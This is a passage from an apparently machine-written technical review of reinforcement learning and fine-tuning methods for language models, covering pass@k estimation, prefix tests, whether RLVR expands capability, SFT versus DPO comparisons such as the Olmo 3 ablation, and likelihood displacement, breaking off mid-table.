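$$\frac{192}{256}\cdot\frac{191}{255}\cdot\frac{190}{254}\cdot\frac{189}{253} \approx 0.31$$

so the estimate of pass@64 is 0.69. Putting $p = 4/256$ straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.64. That shortcut is too low on average, because overestimating $p$ raises the result less than underestimating it lowers the result.

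If no answers are correct, the estimate is zero for every $k$, but a model with a success rate of about 1% could still fail 256 times in a row. Training logs are weaker evidence because they usually hold only a few attempts per problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, even though 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

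Pass@1 can also be low because of how the model formats its answer. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any marked box in it contained the correct result, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) scored higher on every benchmark.

At large $k$ the main danger is lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They used another model to judge the reasoning because there was too much to read by hand. A single false acceptance among 1,024 attempts can make a problem look solved, so they had it judge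 each solution several times and compared lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts. Guessing is less of a concern for code, because a program has to pass a whole test suite.

### Best-of-n with a trusted verifier

In best-of-n selection, the model writes $n$ answers and a judge picks one. The test is useful for comparing two judges on the same answers. If a trusted verifier finds a correct answer in most batches but a learned reward model keeps choosing wrong ones, the model can produce good answers and the reward model fails to select them. If no answer in the batch is correct, changing the judge cannot help. Using only a perfect verifier adds no information beyond pass@n, because the success rate equals pass@n. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and verifier search help most on problems a model solves only occasionally.

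The verifier has to be very accurate when the number of attempts, $n$, is large. Say 1% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of those, plus 2% of the wrong ones. Among 256 attempts it will almost certainly accept at least one, but only about a third of the answers it accepts will be right. Counting every problem with an accepted answer as solved would suggest near-perfect success, so someone needs to check a sample of the chosen answers independently.

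### Success from a correct prefix

A prefix test gives the model the opening of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes correctly. The developer cuts the solution at several points, samples perhaps 32 continuations from each, and compares the success rates. In the school problem, the model might still fail after the lines giving 144 pens and 180 pencils, but usually succeed once the prefix includes their sum, 324. This means the model has trouble with the addition but can usually complete the later steps. If a one-line opening is enough for the model to succeed, its trouble is with starting the solution.

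A prefix can reveal more of the solution than the developer intended. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured this on puzzles where a model combines given numbers into an expression. When the prompt supplied only the numbers and the first operator, the model succeeded 1.7% of the time. When the prompt supplied the reasoning from a successful attempt, the model succeeded 99.8% of the time, because that reasoning also contained the plan for the remaining steps. The paper's main analysis therefore uses prefixes built by a solver program.

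Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a model that had to find the surface area of a cube with three tunnels drilled through it. The model succeeded in two of eight attempts on its own, and in four of eight when given a prefix saying that the tunnels cross, a fact missed in the failed attempts. With only eight attempts in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

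The test can also err in the other direction. A model may fail after a correct prefix because the method or style is unfamiliar. Success after a clean prefix also does not show that the model can continue from the messier prefixes it writes itself.

### The position of the first wrong step

If someone can mark the first wrong step in each failed attempt, the positions help distinguish one missing skill from many scattered slips. The error rate at each step is the number of first errors there divided by the number of attempts that were still correct when they reached it. Raw counts are misleading because fewer attempts reach the later steps without an error. If a model has a 20% chance of going wrong at each step, 100 attempts will contain about 20 first errors at step one, 16 at step two and 13 at step three, even though the steps are equally hard.

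Repeated sampling can roughly locate an error in a wrong attempt without step marks. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cuts a wrong attempt at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and samples continuations from each cut. The success rate tends to fall towards zero as the prefix gets longer, so a sharp drop suggests an error nearby. However, the fall isn't always steady, and a low success rate may instead mean that a hard step lies ahead.

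A model can also recover from an error, although late recoveries seem uncommon. *PS-PPO* (2026) cut each of a maths model's answers off three quarters of the way through and sampled 32 continuations. For 93% of the answers that had ended up correct, at least 80% of the continuations were correct too.

Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one takes less work, but the first difference between them is often only a change of wording. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) found that 512 failed attempts on AIME 2025 shared a median of 58 opening tokens with other attempts by the same model, and usually none with a reference solution. Trained models can also mark steps, but they make errors too.

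### Retesting old skills

Detecting lost behaviour requires running the same tests after each training stage, with the same prompts, sampling settings and verifier. Averages can hide the losses, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compare models question by question. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified answer within a given number of attempts. Each question falls into one of four groups: solved by both models, only by the earlier one, only by the later one, or by neither. In one comparison each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were solved by both.

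Retesting at both small and large $k$ shows whether a skill has become rare or has dropped out of reach. Some apparent changes are chance. Chen and colleagues consider a question with $c$ successes in one batch of 256 attempts and none in the other. If the model's success rate has not changed, the probability that all $c$ successes fall in that one batch is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

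This is 50% for one success and 3% for five, so a question solved once before training and never afterwards is weak evidence of a loss. A retest also can't detect the loss of a skill it doesn't cover.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can do?

These tests are central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiers. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. In one GRPO run on competition problems, pass@1 on the test set rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 its base model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing successes more reliable without adding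 new reasoning. According to a summary in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Karan and Du (2025) matched the results of such training by resampling from a base model without training it further, which supports the same conclusion.

Wen and colleagues replied that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score. When they required correct reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. They also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But the proof assumes that each group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones, so it does not cover problems the model never solves.

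Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of six. The samples are small, but the same reversal appeared in code, where guessing rarely works.

Wu and colleagues used up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. Out of about 3,400 questions, one heavily trained model solved 48 that it had not solved before training, but failed 175 that it had. Every model they tested lost more questions than it gained overall. The gains in reliability were still large. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts both before and after training.

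Chen and colleagues argue that a net loss can hide real gains. A problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly one, so more training on it cannot raise that figure but can still concentrate probability on a few solutions. They followed 265 problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but only three of the 70 had five or more successes, which is weak evidence of gains by their own test of chance. The evidence of losses is stronger, because by the end of training the model no longer solved 152 of 711 problems it could previously solve, and 32 of those had had at least five successes. In a separate experiment, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. The model could probably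 already solve some of those problems, since eight failures don't show that it can't.

The same objection applies to *KARL* (2026), which reports that search agents learned to solve training prompts that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training gets no signal from the hardest problems, but argues that a curriculum can move the limit.

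On this evidence, ordinary runs mainly make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and they lose more rare successes than they gain. Some of the gains are probably real, so the claim that such training adds nothing new is too strong. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Why the threshold is arbitrary

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this means a base model can already solve almost any problem with a written answer, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability.

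Any practical definition therefore needs a threshold, such as Zhao and colleagues' $\epsilon$, and nothing in the model determines what it should be. Developers can at least choose one that suits their purpose, such as one based on the number of attempts per problem they can run during training.

The diagnosis also depends on whether one scores whole answers or individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising each step to 80% makes that about one in nine, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to over 99%. This looks like a new ability when whole answers are scored, but scoring the steps would show that the model has only become more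 reliable at things it could already do.

### Bottlenecks that change during training

A diagnosis applies to one checkpoint and one set of prompts. As Wu and colleagues trained a small model, its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 73%, then ended at 67%. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of questions it had lost the ability to solve grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number it had become able to solve fell from 13 to 5. Chen and colleagues found that between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. In such a run, the bottleneck early on is that successes are rare, but lost behaviour becomes the larger problem later.

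The table lists the bottleneck that each result suggests and a common reason the reading may be wrong.

| Test result | Bottleneck it suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k is low at small k and high at large k | Good behaviour is rare | Lucky guesses, or answers in the wrong format |
| No success even at large k | Good behaviour is out of reach at that budget | Too few attempts, or a verifier that rejects correct answers |
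| Best-of-n with a trusted verifier far exceeds single attempts | Good behaviour is rare | False acceptances |
| A trusted verifier finds good answers that another judge misses | The judge's signal cannot identify good behaviour | Too few batches to compare |
| Success jumps after a correct prefix | The model rarely or never reaches that state unaided | A prefix that reveals the remaining plan |
| Failure continues after a correct prefix | A later step is rare or out of reach | An unfamiliar method or style |
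| First errors concentrate at one step, after adjusting for attempts that reach it | That step is rare or out of reach | An earlier poor choice that made the step hard |
| First errors are scattered | A verdict on the final answer cannot locate the errors | Inconsistent rules for marking steps |
| An old skill declines at small k but not at large k | Later training has made good behaviour rare | A change in answer format |
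| An old skill declines at both small and large k | Later training has removed good behaviour | Chance, if the skill was already rare |

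## When is copying example answers enough, and when do comparisons add something?

Training on example answers can teach a model behaviour it never produces on its own, because the model doesn't have to sample that behaviour first. If the model gives an example token probability $p$, the SFT gradient on the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is $1-p$, so the update is largest for tokens the model would almost never choose.

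Copying a few thousand example answers can also fix format and style. *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five base models on 5,000 maths solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One of them, Olmo3-7B, improved from 23% to 37% on average across seven maths benchmarks, and from 38% to 54% on a programming test, HumanEval+. Maths solutions are unlikely to have taught it much programming, so a good part of the gain probably came from answering in a usable form. Good examples don't always improve a model, though. After training on the same solutions, Qwen3-4B's maths average fell from 39% to 37%, and its score on GSM8K fell from 87% to 74%. The before and after scores aren't strictly comparable, because the base models were tested with different prompts and sampling settings.

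### Prefixes the model would not write itself

SFT trains every token after a prefix taken from the example. When the model later writes on its own, each token follows the model's own text, mistakes included. Suppose an answer has $H$ steps, the model departs from the expert's path with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and it never recovers. A departure at step $t$ then spoils $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

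$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon\,(H-t+1) \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

This grows with the square of the length. At a 1% error rate, the exact expected number is about 0.5 steps out of 10, but 37 out of 100.

Ross and Bagnell proved the classic form of this bound in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it for a task whose total reward is at most $R$: the loss is at most proportional to $RH$ times the error rate per step, which is quadratic in $H$ if every step can earn a point. An environment with only three states can reach the bound. The usual remedy is DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts, an expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. The loss then grows only in proportion to $H$, provided the expert could recover from a wrong action with little loss of reward.

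However, Foster and his co-authors show that imitation with the log loss, which is what SFT uses, often escapes the quadratic cost without any such corrections. Summed over tokens, the log loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. Minimising it therefore fits the distribution of whole answers, and the error of that fit shrinks with the number of examples $n$ regardless of length. For an expert who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

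$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is expected reward, $\pi^*$ the expert, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length $H$ does not appear. The reason is that the learner and the expert write identical text until they first disagree. The probability of a disagreement somewhere in the answer is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's prefixes or the learner's, and training on the expert's prefixes already measures the right quantity.

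This result holds only if the student can represent the expert and the total reward stays bounded, as it does for problems graded only on the final answer. The student must also share parameters across positions, as language models do, or else $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with length. When the expert's solutions vary, as human writers' do, the error generally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. If, in addition, every step earns reward, the number of examples needed again grows with $H^2$. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task. Results on text generation were similar but less clean.

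The first condition is the most likely to fail in practice. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study students that cannot represent their expert, typically because a weaker model is copying a powerful one. Even if some student in the class comes within a squared distance $\epsilon^2$ of the expert, minimizing log loss can select a student whose squared distance is proportional to $\epsilon^2 H$. They also prove that any objective that adds up losses over tokens has a worst-case penalty at least proportional to length. This includes the objectives of DAgger-like methods, so training on the student's own prefixes does not remove the problem in the worst case. The theorems don't establish how often real models come near the worst case, but they give some reason to be more cautious about copying a much larger model's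 long reasoning than about copying short solutions like the one to the school problem.

### Relevant and irrelevant tokens

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train on the same examples as SFT but weight tokens unequally. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives it, which changes the gradient on the token's raw score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. For a token with probability 0.01, the gradient falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, so tokens the model considers unlikely have little effect on training. Anchored SFT (ASFT) adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and PriFT gets its token weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

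Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, object that a token can be unlikely because it clashes with the model's habits or because it is exactly what the example should teach. Their method, CIG-SFT, measures how much the question itself helps to predict each example token, using a frozen model $\pi_0$:

$$i_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Tokens with a larger gain get more weight. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training on 30,000 maths solutions. The results are averaged over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

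| Training | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 51.6% |
| SFT | 13.8% | 42.3% |
| DFT | 26.3% | 49.0% |
| ASFT | 27.6% | 54.8% |
| PriFT, probability version | 30.3% | 56.2% |
| CIG-SFT | 31.5% | 58.6% |

Every trained row used the same examples, so token weighting alone can turn a loss into a large gain. DFT's gain looks like pure reshaping, because pass@16 ended below its starting value. CIG-SFT raised both the per-attempt score and pass@16, slightly exceeding GRPO's 28.0% and 56.2% on the same model. On programming, with a different model, the differences were much smaller, with SFT at 32.8% per attempt and CIG-SFT at 35.4%.

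A token can matter even when the gain from the question is small, though. In the school problem, 324 follows from "144 + 180 =" whether or not the model can see the question. CIG-SFT would probably give that token almost no weight, although it is where the model goes wrong. The final weight also depends on the probability the model currently gives the token. At the setting Gu and colleagues use, a token with probability 0.001 gets a weight of at most about 0.03, compared with 1 under SFT. DFT would give it 0.001. Such methods protect what the model already does but lose much of SFT's ability to introduce something new.

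A second language model can also choose which tokens to train on. *ROSS* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, starts from correct answers that a model wrote earlier in its own training. The second model marks the useful passages, and only those count towards the loss. The rest stays in the prefix, so the model can learn to write a correction after a mistake without also learning to write the mistake. This also eases the problem of unfamiliar prefixes. A model that had been through on-policy distillation averaged 58.4% on six benchmarks. Training it on the selected passages raised this to 62.2%, while training it on all the tokens of the same answers gave 58.5%. The difference was smaller after reinforcement learning on maths, about 77.0% against 76.3%. The improvement depends on the second model's judgements, which the examples don't contain.

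### What an example leaves out

An example gives one acceptable continuation and no information about the others. If the example continues with 324, training on it makes the wrong number 314 less likely, but it also makes a harmless alternative such as "a total of" less likely in the same way.

Ming and colleagues tried to add a signal about what to avoid. At each position of an example, their method samples 256 candidate tokens from the model, rewards those that match the example with 1 and gives the others −0.1. It beat SFT on average maths scores for all five models, by 1.2 to 8.6 points. They attribute the gain to training on the model's own samples. However, the prefixes still come from the example, and the penalty adds less than it seems to. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the example token and $p_a$ that of another token $a$. If the candidates come from the model's unaltered distribution,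 the average update is

$$\nabla p^* - 0.1\sum_{a \neq *}\nabla p_a \;=\; 1.1\,\nabla p^*$$

because the probabilities sum to one. This is DFT's update multiplied by 1.1. The actual method flattens the distribution somewhat before sampling, so the match is not exact, but the penalty still treats every departure from the example as equally bad. To learn that 314 is an error and "a total of" is not, the model needs a judgement from outside the example. A comparison is one way to supply it.

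### Olmo 3: the same answers, copied or compared

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the clearest test of copying example answers against learning from comparisons on the same answers. Both runs started from a 7-billion-parameter development model that had already been through SFT on long reasoning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, without anyone judging the individual pairs. One run continued SFT on the chosen answers, and the other trained on the pairs with DPO.

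| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Olmo 3 before | After SFT on chosen answers | After DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
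| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Continued SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them but lowered MMLU, BBH and IFEval, and it left IFEval lower than SFT did. The size of the gap between the two Qwen models does not predict where DPO helps. The gap was 49 points on BBH, where the score fell, and 31 on AGIEval, where it rose.

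Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the solutions the model had already copied in its first round of SFT, so imitating them no longer helped. If so, the problem was the particular answers rather than the overall ability of the model that wrote them, which was stronger than Olmo 3 on every benchmark. A small model's difficulty in representing a large one could also contribute. The ablation does not separate these explanations.

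The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the interface, because DPO had the rejected answers as well, and its loss measures changes from a reference model, which the SFT run lacked. On AIME, the DPO model also did better at pass@k for $k$ up to 32, so within that budget it did more than make occasional successes reliable. Ettinger and colleagues describe this as expanding what the model can reason about, but 32 attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked those solutions.

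### Learning from the difference within a pair

Olmo 3's pairs are based on an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They propose that a pair can improve a model if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way, even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes and copying it would do nothing or cause harm.

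The first test of this used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
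| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Both answers in the 3-against-2 pairs had fewer headings than the model's own answers, yet training on these pairs increased the model's headings almost fourteenfold, until nearly every word was a heading. The pairs indicated that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. Training on the reversed and equal pairs did not have this effect, so DPO training alone does not explain it.

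The effect is smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 8B model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It scored 62.7 after SFT on its own answers and 63.2 after DPO with the labels reversed.

A larger experiment started from the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average score from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the developers' original preference data, which relied on much larger models, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion model was no stronger than Tülu overall, but it scored 63 on the MATH benchmark where Tülu scored 31, so part of the gain may come from the preferred answers being better than Tülu's own. That explanation is less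 likely on GSM8K, where Tülu rose from 76.0% to 81.5% after training on pairs from two Llama models that both scored lower than it did, at 75.7% and 44.4%.

### Why a weak pair can point the right way

A simple classifier makes the argument exact. Let a student with weights $\theta$ give a point $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. Two teachers label the same points, and the student learns to prefer the first teacher's label $y_c$ to the second's, $y_r$. The gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ is $(y-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x$, so the difference between the two gradients is $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. The student's own prediction cancels, and points on which the teachers agree have no effect. If the points follow a standard normal distribution, the average is

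$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c-y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big(\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r\big)$$

where the hats mark the teachers' weights scaled to length one. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between the true weights and those of the two teachers and the student. The part of the update that points towards the truth is proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are worse than the student.

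The rest of the update is noise, and it matters where that noise points. Geng and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student improves with high probability if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here $u_0$ is the student's error, the part of its scaled weights at right angles to the truth, and $u_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. If $u_\Delta$ points in the same direction as $u_0$, training amplifies the student's error. This rarely happens in high dimensions, where two unrelated errors are almost at right angles. It may happen more often with language models, because they learn from much the same text and could share errors.

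Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answers dominates. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the two answers in a pair are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ (chosen) and $\pi_l$ (rejected):

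$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Both views fit this formula. Suppose that 80% of the reference model's answers show their working, compared with 60% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. Copying the chosen answers would pull the model down to 60%. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the model's original odds of showing the working, 4 to 1, by $(0.6/0.3)/(0.4/0.7) = 3.5$. The new odds are 14 to 1, or 93%, which is an example of delta learning. If the rejected answers instead come from the reference model, so that 80% of them show their working, the formula gives exactly 60%, the same result as imitating the chosen answers. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference between chosen and rejected answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in the first case rise to about a million to one,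 much as the model in the other experiment ended up putting a heading on nearly every word.

The experiments may also be compatible. Across 21 sets of pairs, Geng and colleagues found that results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. If the pairs that Pan and colleagues used were already past that level, making the rejected answers worse would have changed little. The two groups still disagree about chosen answers, since Geng and colleagues found little further benefit from raising the quality of those answers above the model's own level.

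Rejected answers may matter mainly on new kinds of prompt. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated DPO's push towards chosen answers from its push away from rejected ones. At each checkpoint, they measured whether each push moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On prompts like those in training, only the push towards chosen answers clearly did. On related prompts from another dataset, the push away from rejected answers moved the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later. The measure doesn't show whether those final answers were good.

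### When both probabilities fall

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's by 10, the gap grows by 8 and the loss falls, but the preferred answer has only 14% of its former probability. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

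Training on comparisons with DPO can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

The main cause appears to be similarity between the two answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step that raised the probability of one answer also raised the probability of reworded versions of it. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer can likewise lower that of similar answers, and if the preferred answer is similar enough, this effect can outweigh the direct increase. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theorem showing that the preferred answer's probability can fall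 for this reason. The relevant similarity is between the vectors that represent the text inside the network. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by this similarity and prevented the loss of refusals by removing the highest-scoring pairs.

Filtering can remove the pairs that show most precisely what to change. In the school problem, the pair that best locates the error would share every line up to the sum, then give 324 in one answer and 314 in the other. But training on such a similar pair may well cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that similar pairs may still hold useful local information, even if a loss based on the gap cannot use them safely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) keeps the pairs and changes the measure of distance from the reference model.

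A fall in the probability of both answers does the most harm when both are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 sets of answer pairs, and only two sets made it worse. Those two sets paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The probability of both answers fell during training, and the model presumably got worse because this suppressed good behaviour. If both answers are worse than what the model usually writes, lowering their probability should matter much less.

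Even when the chosen and rejected answers differ a lot, the model can learn the wrong thing. If the chosen answers happen to be longer or have more headings, DPO will reinforce those features along with any real improvement, and it can push them well beyond their level in the data. For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted answer lengths in the preference data to keep responses short.

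### Conditions for each interface

Copying is enough when someone can supply better answers than the model's own and the model is capable of reproducing them. It is the natural choice for behaviour the model never shows, because a comparison would also need an answer containing that behaviour. It also suits a fixed format, where the target is definite and going past it would be a mistake. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to copy answers from Qwen models of different sizes, copying helped only if the source was stronger than the student, and it helped more as the source got stronger. Olmo 3 shows that a stronger source isn't always sufficient, so a short trial run is a better guide than the source's benchmark scores. Copying can also erode other skills, so the trial should test those as well as the target behaviour.

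Comparisons are more useful once the model already writes reasonable answers and better ones are hard to obtain, as long as someone can still tell good answers from bad. Even a rough ranking can work, such as preferring the answer from the larger model. In one of Geng and colleagues' datasets, this ranking matched the language model GPT-4o's judgments on about 80% of pairs, and training on either set of labels gave similar average scores. The chosen answers should not be much worse than the model's own, since the weakest source of chosen answers they tried brought smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers predicted.

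Two simple checks can catch most of the failures. The first is to train with the preference labels reversed. If that helps as much as training with the correct labels, the gain doesn't come from the preferences. The second is to track the probability of the preferred answers during training. If it falls, the model has become less likely to write them, even if the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows.

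## Do comparisons tell more than scores?

Exact scores imply every comparison. If one answer deserves a 7 and another a 6, the first is better. But a label that records only the winner doesn't show how large the gap is or whether either answer is good. The same holds for a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the marks for two answers determine which one wins, but the result doesn't reveal which criteria the winner met. Whether asking for comparisons instead of scores loses useful information depends on how accurate the scores are and what training requires.

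### Turning comparisons back into scores

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that for many problems the loss is small. Their method converts comparisons into rewards, so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. It keeps one fixed output as a baseline. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new output, people compare the new output with the baseline several times, and the share of wins $\bar{o}$ gives an estimate of the gap in reward:

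$$\hat{r} = \sigma^{-1}(\bar{o})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the link function, which turns a gap in reward into a probability of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an output that beats another 73% of the time has a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. With 100 comparisons, that estimate would typically be off by about 0.2.

The method also keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. If they nearly agree about a new output, it uses their estimate and no person has to judge anything. As a result, the algorithm needs no more samples than it would with true rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to

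$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where $d$ measures how complex the reward function could be, $g$ is the error the algorithm tolerates, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is 0.20 when the gap is 1 and 0.0066 when the gap is 5, so allowing for gaps of 5 instead of 1 raises the bound almost 900-fold. People choose a far better answer nearly every time, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. Wang and colleagues also show that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the learner doesn't know the link function. When preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no set of scores fits them. The goal then becomes a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other.

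### Two raters with different standards

The argument for scores depends on the scores being exact, but raters use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater scores every answer two points too low and a generous one scores every answer two points too high. Each rates two of three answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | True quality | Strict rater | Generous rater | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
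| X | 7 | 5 | not rated | 5 |
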